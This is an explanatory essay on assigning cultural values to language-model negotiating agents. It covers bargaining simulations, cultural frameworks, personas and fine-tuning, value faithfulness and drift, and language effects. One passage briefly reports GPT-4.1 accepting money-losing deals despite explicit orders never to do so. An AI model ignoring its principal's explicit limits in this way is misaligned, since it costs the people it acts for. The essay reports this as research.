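# Cultural Values in Language-Model Agents and Conflict in Simulated Negotiations

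## Values, cultures and negotiating agents

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can negotiate with one another in writing, and researchers use them to simulate bargaining between people from different cultures. In an invented example of such a simulation, a supplier has delivered machine parts nine days late under a contract that sets a penalty of 1 per cent of the price for each day. One model acts for the supplier and is instructed to put keeping the relationship first, while another acts for the buyer and is instructed to put the written contract first. The supplier's agent apologises and offers a discount on the next order, but the buyer's agent cites the penalty clause and asks for 9 per cent. The supplier's agent then mentions the firms' ten good years of trade, and the buyer's agent cites the clause again. They reach the turn limit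 without a settlement, though half the penalty and a discount would have served both firms better than a lawsuit.

The two agents differ in their value priorities, the order or weight that each gives to values when they compete. Agents form a mixed pair if their priorities come from descriptions of two different cultures, and a same-culture pair if they come from the same description. A failed negotiation between a mixed pair shows very little on its own. To find out whether the instructions changed anything, an experimenter has to run the case again with agents that lack them. The experimenter also needs same-culture pairs to test whether the difference between the agents caused the failure, because two contract-first agents might deadlock just as often. Only evidence about people, not more simulated runs, can show whether a real buyer and a real supplier from the two societies would quarrel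 in that way.

### How a simulated negotiation runs

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over several turns by writing messages and choosing actions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which a seller agent and a buyer agent bargain over a single item from a real Craigslist or Amazon listing. Each has a private limit, called a reservation price, which is the least the seller will take or the most the buyer will pay. The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and they alternate for at most ten rounds. At each turn an agent first writes reasoning that its opponent cannot see, then takes up to three actions. It can send a message, make an offer, accept or reject one, look up past prices, or quit.

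Messages are separate from binding offers so that software can score every negotiation automatically. In free conversation, a price may be a firm offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and software cannot reliably distinguish these. A negotiation ends when one side accepts an offer, when one side quits, or when the rounds run out. An impasse is either of the last two, where the sides reach no agreement.

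If the buyer's limit is *b*, the seller's limit is *s* and they agree on price *p*, the buyer scores *b* − *p* and the seller scores *p* − *s*. Their scores add up to *b* − *s*, whatever the price. With limits of $100 and $60, a sale at $90 gives the seller $30 of the available $40, or 75 per cent. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, no price suits both and the right outcome is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues made a third of their cases like this. Researchers who study culture can easily miss this, and if they count every impasse as a conflict, they will include some sensible refusals.

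The Yale-led team ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models, all current in 2025 and since superseded, played both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own cost, then conceded quickly, and took 77 per cent of the available gain while still closing 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. Among buyers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and closed the fewest deals, and it got 24.3 per cent of the gain. The buyer's average share ranged from 11.6 to 61.8 per cent, depending on which two models met.

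No agent in that tournament was assigned a culture, so a study that gives different cultures to different models could find a huge gap that has nothing to do with culture. Such a study also needs to swap the roles, because when o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 67.7 per cent. GPT-4.1, selling to o3, accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of the cases where no deal made sense, despite explicit orders never to do so. An instruction such as "Put the relationship first" is much vaguer than a limit in dollars, so an opponent could presumably get an agent to abandon it more easily.

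Most experiments on values need negotiations over more than a price. In the late-delivery case, the parties might discuss the penalty, the discount, the apology and the next delivery date. Each side gives every issue a weight, and its result is the weighted sum of how much it won on each issue. In *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of role-played online disputes, participants set their own weights by dividing 100 points among four issues. The joint gain is the sum of the two sides' results, each calculated with that side's own weights.

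### What the experimenter changes

Cultural conditioning means giving an agent a culture's values or norms through instructions, examples, memory or further training. The supplier may care more about the relationship than about money, which is a value priority. A norm, by contrast, is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour, usually with a penalty for breaking it. For example, traders in the supplier's country may hold that nobody should mention penalties before an apology, and may think less of anyone who does. A person can follow a norm without caring about what it protects.

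Personality is how someone tends to behave across situations, for example warmly or forcefully, and two people with identical priorities can have completely different personalities. Language is distinct from both priorities and personality, since an agent can negotiate in Arabic or in English under the same instructions.

Experiments often change several of these factors at once. For example, a persona (the description of a person that an agent is told to act as) might be "a courteous, patient purchasing manager from Osaka who values harmony." This sets a nationality, a temperament and a value, and the experimenter may well write it in Japanese. If agents with this persona reach more deals, any of these factors could be the cause.

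An agent's style alone seems to be enough to change how a negotiation ends. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited 278 people from over 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over chairs, tables, rental contracts and jobs. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness, sympathy, interest in the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness, pressing one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but risked more impasses. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entry that was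 told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it.

These are correlations between whole prompts and outcomes, and people who ask for warmth may also write better prompts in other respects. Even so, the correlations suggest an alternative explanation for many cultural results. Telling an agent to act as a member of a relationship-minded culture probably makes its messages friendlier. If its deal rate then rises, the friendlier tone could account for the whole increase, even if the agent's priorities had no effect. Testing this requires varying tone and priorities separately.

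### Deals and disputes

Both of those tournaments involved deal-making, which is negotiation over a possible future exchange. The late-delivery case is a dispute, which is negotiation over a grievance about a past event. Hale and colleagues complain that researchers in language and computing have used "negotiation" to mean deal-making and neglected disputes, although the two work differently. A buyer who dislikes one car dealer can go to another, but disputants already have a relationship that has gone wrong, so each has to consider what they would lose by ending it.

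Emotions are stronger and positions harder in disputes than in deal-making, and the same move can have opposite effects in the two. Hale and colleagues summarise earlier research in which expressing anger brings concessions in deal-making but provokes more anger in disputes. This can lead to escalation, in which each side answers the other's hostile move with one at least as hostile. So a finding about agents haggling over a chair may not apply to agents arguing about who was at fault. Many real cases mix the two, as when the supplier offers a discount on the next order to try to turn a dispute into a deal.

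### Four ways to describe a culture

Experimenters mostly base an agent's culture on descriptions from four research traditions. These traditions measure different things, only some of which are characteristics of individuals.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The chapter *Schwartz Value Theory* defines values at the individual level as desirable goals that guide people's lives, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power, achievement and hedonism (self-enhancement) are opposite benevolence and universalism (self-transcendence). Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) are opposite tradition, conformity and security (conservation). The theory also has a national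 level, but the ten values describe individuals. Researchers measure these values with questionnaires, and some now give the same questionnaires to agents. For instance, in *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened or removed each of the ten values in LLM agents and measured the shift with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire.

The late-delivery agents clash even though their values are neighbours on this circle. Keeping a relationship is close to benevolence, and keeping to a contract is close to conformity. On Schwartz's account, most people can serve both without much strain. The agents clash because their instructions rank the two values for a case in which they happen to conflict.

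Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared whole countries. His model has six dimensions:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal;
- uncertainty avoidance, or how uneasy ambiguity makes them;
- individualism against collectivism;
- masculinity against femininity, roughly competition against care;
- long-term against short-term orientation;
- indulgence against restraint.

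A country gets one score on each dimension, based on the average answers of comparable samples. The scores describe nations, not smaller groups or individuals. Hofstede's research, as summarised in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, found that national cultures differ mostly in values, while organisations differ mostly in practices such as symbols and rituals. Two firms from the same city could therefore share values but handle a late delivery quite differently. The essay cautions that outsiders can only infer values from how people act, and that questionnaire answers are also a kind of action that researchers should not always take literally.

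The World Values Survey collects individuals' answers to questions about religion, family, work and politics, and now covers more than 120 societies. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life. Each point on the map is the average of individual answers from one country. The survey appeals to people who build agents because it supplies the actual distribution of answers to each question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, picked one country from each of eight clusters on the map and trained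 an agent on that country's answers. Very little of the survey is about bargaining, however, so a model has to infer what a view on religion or authority implies for a contract term such as a penalty clause.

The distinction between dignity, honour and face cultures bears most directly on conflict, because it concerns what an insult does to a person's worth. In a dignity culture people regard worth as intrinsic, so an attack does little to it. In an honour culture a person has to claim worth and defend it. Others confer worth in a face culture, as they do in an honour culture, but a person who retaliates loses still more of it. Researchers usually associate dignity cultures with Western societies, honour cultures with the Middle East and South America, and face cultures with East Asia. According to Hale and colleagues, the typical response to a broken norm is a shrug in a dignity culture,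 hot anger in an honour culture and a shutting down of all emotional expression in a face culture. They measured the distinction using an 18-item scale with statements such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor." Participants answered with their own culture in mind, so the scale records what each participant thinks the people around them believe, which may differ from what the participant believes.

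### Averages and individuals

All this is open to an objection much older than language models, that a national average describes a nation rather than an individual negotiator. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* examines five articles from leading management, marketing and accounting journals and finds that each commits this fallacy by projecting national characteristics onto individuals or organisations. The paper argues that the fallacy has led to invalid theories and to stereotypes that practitioners still use.

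Giving an agent the majority view of its country can badly mislead a simulation. Suppose 60 per cent of managers in one country would put the relationship first, and 60 per cent in another would put the contract first. If an experimenter turns each majority into a persona, the agents' priorities clash every time. If one real manager is drawn at random from each country, the expected clash occurs in only 36 per cent of pairs. In 48 per cent, the managers have the same priority, and in the remaining 16 per cent, each has the priority expected of the other.

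Defenders of Hofstede's dimensions reply that he built them to compare nations and said so. They argue that the scores explain patterns across whole countries, and that the fault lies with those who apply them to individuals. This seems a fair defence of the dimensions, but it does not justify a simulation that gives an agent a country's scores and tells it to act as one buyer, since both defenders and critics reject applying national scores to individuals. The experimenter could instead build many agents per country and let them vary as its people do, or have the agent speak for an institution.

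*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that, across 82 countries, individuals differ substantially in their value priorities, but the average priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order. If that is right, personas that give two nations opposite values exaggerate the differences between the nations and ignore the differences among people within each.

### Agents that already bargain for people

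Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan. *PieArena* (2026) compared leading models with a record of 167 negotiation sessions between people at an elite business school, and found that the models performed at the level of MBA students. Such agents may soon settle disputes without human supervision, such as one over a late delivery between firms in different countries.

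The best evidence on agents that act for real individuals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which copies of the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees and then bought and sold their belongings for them, with no human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial markets, some people had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair.

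Instructions about negotiating style made little difference. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold no more often and paid no less, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that a prompt's warmth and dominance were associated with clear differences in results. The two findings may not conflict, because sixty-nine colleagues in a friendly market are too few to reveal a modest effect, and Vaccaro's competitors wrote whole strategies, while Anthropic's employees gave only a few remarks in an interview. But a cultural persona is usually just an instruction too, and it would be rash to assume that it affects outcomes more than an instruction to make low offers.

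The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books and reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. After a five-minute chat with a person, an agent's ranking of ten books matched that person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they served. A developer could easily fill that kind of gap by inferring people's preferences from their nationality, but this would be an ecological fallacy, and the agent would be acting on it with someone else's money.

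## How an agent is given a culture and whether it holds

Researchers built negotiating agents with cultures well before language models could bargain. *Cultural Differentiation of Negotiating Agents* (Gert Jan Hofstede, Jonker and Verwaart, 2010) used a country's scores on five of Geert Hofstede's dimensions (all but indulgence) to adjust a bargaining formula. This method is a useful comparison for later work because the whole effect of culture is visible in the formula.

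### Culture as numbers in a formula

The Dutch agents trade goods whose real quality only the seller knows. A bid consists of a price, a quality level and the presence or absence of a certificate from an independent tester. An agent scores each bid *b* as

*U*(*b*) = *w*₁*V*(*b*) + *w*₂*Q*(*b*) + *w*₃*R*(*b*)

where *V* is the business value of the bid, *Q* reflects a taste for top quality beyond what the market pays for it, and *R* reflects a taste for safety from being cheated. The weights add up to 1, so an agent's value priorities are simply three numbers. Four more numbers control how it bargains: how much it will concede in total, how fast it concedes, how close an offer must come before it accepts, and how readily it walks away.

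Verwaart (2011), in *Agent-Based Modeling of Culture's Consequences for Trade*, describes how culture changes an agent's parameters. Each of a country's scores on the cultural dimensions, scaled from 0 to 1, pushes some parameters up or down. For example, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity raise an agent's impatience, the probability that it quits when bargaining stalls, while long-term orientation lowers it. Only the strongest push in each direction counts, and the model subtracts one from the other. Suppose uncertainty avoidance pushes impatience up with a strength of 0.9, masculinity pushes it up with 0.6, and long-term orientation pushes it down with 0.5. The net push is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Impatience is normally 0.3 and can rise to 0.7 at most, so it moves 0.4 of the way between them, to 0.46.

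Some effects also depend on the partner. Agents from a hierarchical culture concede more to someone of higher status, and agents from a collectivist culture are more patient with members of their own group. In test runs with eight suppliers and eight customers, strongly collectivist agents failed to agree in 13 per cent of negotiations within their group and 65 per cent of those with outsiders.

The modellers also gave some agents American scores and others Japanese ones. Pairs of American agents failed in 70 per cent of negotiations. Japanese suppliers failed to agree with American customers in 81 per cent, and American suppliers never agreed with Japanese customers. This seems to match an experiment published by Brett and Okumura in 1998, in which human American and Japanese negotiators achieved lower joint gains with each other than with their compatriots. But pairs of Japanese agents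 failed 90 per cent of the time when the modellers treated them as complete strangers. The figure fell to 60 per cent only after the modellers halved the "group distance" between them, on the assumption that Japanese traders feel closer to one another than to Americans. Much of the result therefore comes from this assumption.

Verwaart acknowledges that there was no evidence for the form or size of the effects, and that the tests verify the program without showing that its behaviour is believable. The rules came from written descriptions of how people in each kind of culture are supposed to bargain, and most of the tests checked that the agents then bargained that way. Still, an agent like this can't fail to hold its culture, because its culture is just its settings, whereas a language model given a culture may not hold it.

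### Personas and value statements

Experimenters usually give an LLM agent a culture by describing a person in words and telling the model to be that person, because the model has no labelled weight for a cultural trait that they could adjust directly. The shortest personas name only a country, while longer ones add age, sex, religion, education and work. An early example, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), compared models' answers with surveys from Egypt and the United States. The answers fit the Egyptian survey better when the prompt made the model reason about a person's background as an anthropologist might.

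People who write personas by hand are likely to put their own ideas of the culture into them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) avoids this by generating four personas per country from World Values Survey averages, one each for young, middle-aged and older people and one for the whole population. However, each persona still describes a group average rather than an individual.

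A direct statement of value priorities can leave out nationality, as when the supplier's agent was told to put the relationship first. Many prompts combine the two methods. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives a sample persona of a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is "strongly traditional and authority-respecting" and trusts other people. A model may already associate certain values with elderly Australian Catholics, and these could reinforce the stated values or work against them.

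Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of country personas on fairly recent models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 combinations of language and country. In some prompts they asked the model to answer as a person from the country, and in others to predict how such a person would answer. They measured how far each answer lay from the country's real distribution of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this distance with that of the model's ordinary answer in English.

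Personas changed the models' answers a good deal but brought them only slightly closer to real people's answers. For GPT-5.4, the average distance fell from 0.344 to 0.313, or about 9 per cent. Across the four models, the reduction ranged from about 6 to 16 per cent. When GPT-5.4 predicted people's answers instead of playing a persona, the distance fell to 0.270, more than twice the improvement. Prediction was also clearly more accurate than role-play for Gemini and Qwen, but only barely for Claude. A model seems able to have information about a country that it doesn't use when it plays someone from there. An experimenter could perhaps ask for the prediction first and then write it into the persona as a statement of values, which Wedgwood and colleagues did not try.

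These distances make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Each model gave one answer per question and prompt, but people within a country disagree. If 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away from the distribution, and no single answer would be closer. The comparison between prompts is therefore more informative than the size of the remaining gap.

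The gains were also uneven, with the largest for religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and the smallest for trust in institutions and views on democracy. This is a drawback for simulating negotiations, because whether a buyer insists on the written contract presumably depends more on trust in courts and officials than on belief in God.

Some experimenters check that a persona has taken effect before they use it. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gave models the Schwartz Value Survey under the same cultural personas as in its main experiment. This precaution is easy, and more studies should take it. But survey respondents rate values directly, one at a time, which nobody does in a negotiation. An agent might rate tradition as very important on the survey and then argue about a late delivery exactly as it would have without the persona.

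### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, so it changes the model itself and not just its instructions. Zhang and colleagues at Peking University chose this method because they think prompts often can't get a safety-trained model to represent the values of particular regions or minorities. They built one agent each for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand.

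For every survey question they set a target of *K* training examples per country. An option that a share *s* of respondents chose gets

round(*s* × *K*)

examples. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of respondents chose the three options and *K* is 10, the options get 5, 3 and 2 examples. Minority opinions therefore stay in the training data in proportion, except for very rare ones. With *K* = 10, an option that 4 per cent of people chose gets round(0.4) = 0 examples, and in general an option disappears if its share is below 1/(2*K*).

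Multiple-choice answers don't teach a model to converse, so a language model rewrites each question as an open one and each answer as a reply of two or three paragraphs, with instructions to keep the original position without softening it. The rewritten pair is then checked with another prompt for neutralised, westernised or exaggerated values and for values that the original didn't contain. If a pair fails, the conversion runs again until each option has its quota. This produced about 150,000 examples, which the team used to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

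This method is much more careful than a one-line persona, but the survey supplies only the positions, because respondents in Iraq or Thailand ticked an option and gave no reasons. The reasons, which make up most of the agent's training text, are a language model's prediction of what someone from that culture would say, and the conversion prompt includes an instruction to bring in "traditional perspectives". It is also somewhat unclear whom such an agent represents. Its training data contain both the majority's and the minority's answers to the same question, so it is more like a panel than a person and might take different sides on different occasions. An experimenter who wants one buyer with one set of priorities would probably have to add a persona as well.

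The team concluded that the agents capture the distinctive characteristics of their cultures. On the Hofstede dimensions this is hard to accept. Their Chinese agent scored 63.75 on individualism and their American agent 50. The Russian agent was the most individualist of the eight, at 110, and the Danish one the least, at −13.3. In Geert Hofstede's data the United States is one of the most individualist countries (Verwaart's model gives it 0.9 out of 1). Part of the trouble is the questionnaire. The individualism score comes from four questions about an ideal job:

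35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (a respected job − interesting work) + a constant

Each item is the average rating on a five-point scale, so a one-point change in one item moves the score by 35. The constant is the same for every country and can't affect their order. Hofstede's questionnaire is meant to compare large matched samples of people, and it may be a poor instrument for testing a model that learned from a different survey. Even so, the Chinese agent scored as more individualist than the American one, which is a reason for caution about describing it as "collectivist" in a simulation.

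### Losing the spread of opinion

Surveys of language models have repeatedly found a WEIRD bias, a lean towards the views of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove it. When Zhang and colleagues had their regional agents debate one another, non-Western agents tended to move towards the Western position, and the team's explanation is that the values from the original training remain in place underneath. (Their own negotiation procedure, described later, is an attempt to prevent this.)

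Ziaei found that the bias can also take another form, in which a model gives non-Western countries roughly the right average opinion but treats everyone who lives there as the same person. Ziaei fine-tuned models on 100,000 respondent-question pairs from twelve countries and tested them on 10,000 more pairs with questions they had not seen in training. The models had to predict each real respondent's answer from a persona based on that respondent. Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones, and 0 means they all agree.

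Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, the open 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent. That is a modest score, given that always choosing the most popular answer to each question gets 52.6 per cent. The fine-tuned model's spread ratio was 0.50 overall, between 0.70 and 0.87 for WEIRD countries, and 0.11 for Nigeria. If real Nigerians' answers to a question had a standard deviation of 3 points, the simulated Nigerians' answers would have one of about a third of a point. Making the model's output more random raised the overall ratio only to 0.51, even at the highest setting Ziaei tried. Mixing in answers from a model without this training raised Nigeria's ratio to 0.36.

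The loss of disagreement began before survey fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B, the base model for Tulu 3, had a ratio of 1.22, so its simulated people disagreed slightly too much. The first stage of instruction training, which nearly all chatbots go through, cut the ratio to 0.59 while adding less than one point of accuracy. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity after fine-tuning on the same survey. The gap between Western and other countries may depend on the model, since Ziaei found only a small gap in a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

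The Peking University agents might do better because their training data keep each country's proportions, whereas Ziaei trained models to predict individuals, which rewards a safe guess. But Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with human populations only on national averages, so they have not shown that training preserves these proportions.

In a negotiation experiment, the loss of spread would exaggerate how often pairs clash. In the earlier example of two countries, 60 per cent of managers in each hold the typical priority, so only 36 per cent of real pairs would have the expected clash. If nearly all the simulated managers in each country hold that country's typical priority, nearly every simulated pair will clash, even if the model has the national averages exactly right.

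### Whether the values show in conversation

All these tests use survey questions. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) instead had agents talk to each other and looked for the assigned values in what they wrote. They distinguish value faithfulness, whether an agent expresses its assigned values at the start, from value drift, a change in the values it expresses over repeated interactions.

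The study used 1,238 agents, each based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The researchers used each respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to place them high, medium or low on its two axes, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the questions cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism and autonomy. Each agent's prompt included its position on both axes, a short biography with details such as age, country, religion, family and job, and one of four communication styles, chosen at random.

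The agents held 3,895 conversations, about six each, on 15 topics such as water limits for farmers, automation in shops and the retirement age. Each conversation was a private exchange between two agents from different cultural backgrounds about a comment in a social media group. Before writing each reply, which could be at most 30 words, an agent estimated the other's values, judged how compelling the other's position was, decided whether to adapt or hold firm, and considered whether to revise its own values. After each conversation a model wrote a summary that became part of the agent's memory for the next one.

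The researchers ran the experiments with three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model with public weights. Gemini 3 Flash served as judge. It read each agent's conversations and rated the agent on a five-point scale for each axis, for example strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular or strongly secular. Under strict scoring, an agent given traditional values is faithful only if the judge rates it strongly traditional or leaning traditional. Lenient scoring also accepts "balanced". The faithfulness score covers the first two conversations, before the agent has accumulated much memory.

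| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drift, strict | Drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

More than half the agents failed the strict test from the outset, and few changed afterwards. Low drift does not necessarily mean that agents held their assigned values, because drift here means a departure from what an agent expressed in its first two conversations. An agent that ignored its assigned values throughout counts as stable.

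The set-up also discouraged drift. Every turn's prompt repeated the agent's assigned values and included a statement that values are deeply ingrained and need time and repeated engagement to change. The later rating covered the whole history, including the first two conversations, which made up about a third of it on average. These figures don't measure how long an agent would keep its values if it received them only once, at the start of a long negotiation.

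### Where the moderates went

Agents with moderate values on both axes made up 19.8 per cent of the population at the start. By the end, the judge put 13.0 per cent in that group with GPT-4o, 7.7 per cent with Gemini and 6.6 per cent with Gemma. The group with traditional and survival values grew from 10.3 per cent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 per cent respectively. Some initially rare combinations, such as secular and survival values, also became more common.

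The usual WEIRD bias would have moved the agents towards secular and self-expression values instead. Atif and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' tendency to frame such topics in terms of survival. The topics themselves may be partly responsible, because the judge's instructions define survival values by economic and physical security, stability and avoidance of risk, and it's hard to discuss crop prices, unemployment benefits or pensions for long without mentioning these. If so, the same thing would happen in a negotiation over a penalty clause, where everyone talks about money and risk whatever their values.

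The scoring might also partly explain the loss of moderates. The strict and lenient rules are worded for agents assigned to one end of an axis, and it's unclear what a moderate agent had to do to count as faithful. In the statistical analysis, agents assigned to either end were more often faithful than those in the middle. That could mean models are bad at being moderate, which seems plausible, or that the test was harder for moderates to pass.

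### What helped and what hurt

To test whether the biographies were interfering with the assigned values, the researchers ran the simulation again with 82 agents whose prompts gave their values but no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was 71.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.3 per cent for Gemini and 39.0 per cent for Gemma. Drift was slightly higher, at 3.7, 4.9 and 8.5 per cent, but these figures represent only three, four and seven agents.

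The researchers picked these 82 agents from the original set to cover all combinations of values evenly, while the full set followed the survey and had more of the common combinations. Some of the improvement could come from that difference. With so few agents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Gemma's gain of seven points may be chance. The other two models' gains of 24 and 27 points are harder to attribute to chance or to the selection of agents. A biography probably makes the model follow its learned associations with a retired Egyptian farmer or a Danish student, even where the prompt says that this person thinks differently. If an experimenter wants an agent that puts relationships first, it seems better to state that in the prompt and leave out the biography.

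The most important finding for negotiation is that agents with the persuasive style were far more likely to be unfaithful in all three models, with odds ratios of 5.04 for GPT-4o, 3.29 for Gemini and 3.26 for Gemma. If, for example, 40 per cent of agents with the comparison style were unfaithful, an odds ratio of 5.04 would imply about 77 per cent for otherwise similar agents with the persuasive style. Because the researchers assigned styles at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than their findings on class or gender, which were not varied separately from the rest of a respondent's profile.

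This looks like a serious problem for cultural simulations of bargaining, because negotiators are there to persuade. The researchers conjecture that an instruction to persuade triggers habits of argument the model learned in training, which favour what sounds convincing and socially acceptable over what the persona would say. In the late-delivery case, a supplier's agent told to value harmony and also to win the argument might neglect harmony and cite the contract.

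But the "persuasive" style in this study meant trying hard to convince others while being unreceptive to their views. By elimination, the comparison style was both persuasive and receptive, and agents with that style held their values better. With GPT-4o and Gemini, agents that were neither persuasive nor receptive also held their values poorly. So refusing to listen may do as much damage as trying to persuade. A negotiator that argues its case and takes the other side's points seriously might keep its assigned values reasonably well. This would be easy to test by varying the two instructions in an actual bargaining task.

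### How far to trust the judge

The whole study depends on a language model's judgments of other language models' conversations. To choose the judge, the researchers had two people from different cultural backgrounds rate 40 conversations and compared their ratings with those of two models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.10. Individually, one person agreed with Gemini fairly well (0.67) and the other much less (0.35).

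That is weak support for percentages reported to a decimal place, and Atif and colleagues call them approximate. They are more confident in the contrast between frequent failure at the start and rare drift afterwards, which appeared in all three models. But an unreliable judge could also produce this contrast. Gemini rated the first two conversations and the whole history in the same reply, so if it misread an agent's way of talking, it probably did so both times. The agent would then appear to have failed at the start and not drifted afterwards.

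The judge is probably not the whole problem. In the runs without biographies, it found the assigned values in about 70 per cent of agents for two of the models, so it can evidently recognise them when they are present. The more even mix of values among those 82 agents may account for some of this, but it still seems likelier that many agents with biographies really did fail to show their assigned values.

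### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and both are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Models have since become much better at following long, complicated instructions, so current ones may no longer fail half the time.

Tests on newer models suggest that at least part of the problem remains. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, giving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a country persona moved their answers only a little towards those of the people they were playing. Among the models Ziaei tested without survey fine-tuning, GPT-5.4-mini predicted respondents' answers no better than GPT-4o (51.0 against 52.8 per cent), with a spread ratio of 0.65 against 0.58. The full-sized GPT-5.4 may do better. Both studies asked survey questions, so neither shows what a newer agent does after ten turns of argument. Researchers are starting to build tests for this, such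 as *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents keep a persona over long series of decisions.

Until there are results from actual bargaining, an experimenter can't assume that two agents assigned different cultures will negotiate with those cultures' values. If each agent has a 44 per cent chance of expressing its assigned values, and the two chances are independent, both agents do so in about one pair in five. At 71 per cent, both do so in about half of pairs. In the remaining pairs, at least one agent negotiates with values other than those assigned, so the difference between the two agents may be smaller or larger than intended, or absent.

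It is safer to report results for all pairs, along with the share in which both agents expressed their assigned values, than to have people read the transcripts and keep only those pairs. If stubborn, forceful agents lose their assigned values more often, the remaining pairs will contain more receptive agents, which may well reach more agreements simply because they are receptive.

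## How the language of a negotiation changes its outcome

The language an agent negotiates in may itself be a cultural cue. A model learns Korean mostly from text by Korean speakers, including their haggling, complaints and business letters, and it may have learned different bargaining habits from this text than from English text. If so, two agents with identical instructions would negotiate differently in the two languages, even though nobody had assigned them a culture. An experimenter who has a Korean buyer write in Korean just to add realism may therefore also change how the buyer bargains.

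A language effect is a change in a negotiation's outcome when only the language changes, and a value effect is a change in the outcome when only the agents' value priorities change. Switching the negotiation to Korean could produce a value effect if it leads an agent to give harmony higher priority. It could also change the outcome because an instruction sounds milder in translation, the model is less competent in Korean, or Korean text is more polite regardless of the writer's priorities.

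### Whether a language brings values with it

The best-known evidence that language changes the outcome comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE tests from cultural psychology in English and Chinese. The answers in Chinese were more focused on the group and on context than those in English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a practical consequence. When the researchers asked GPT which of two slogans an insurer should use, it tended to choose "Your family's future" in Chinese and "Your future" in English.

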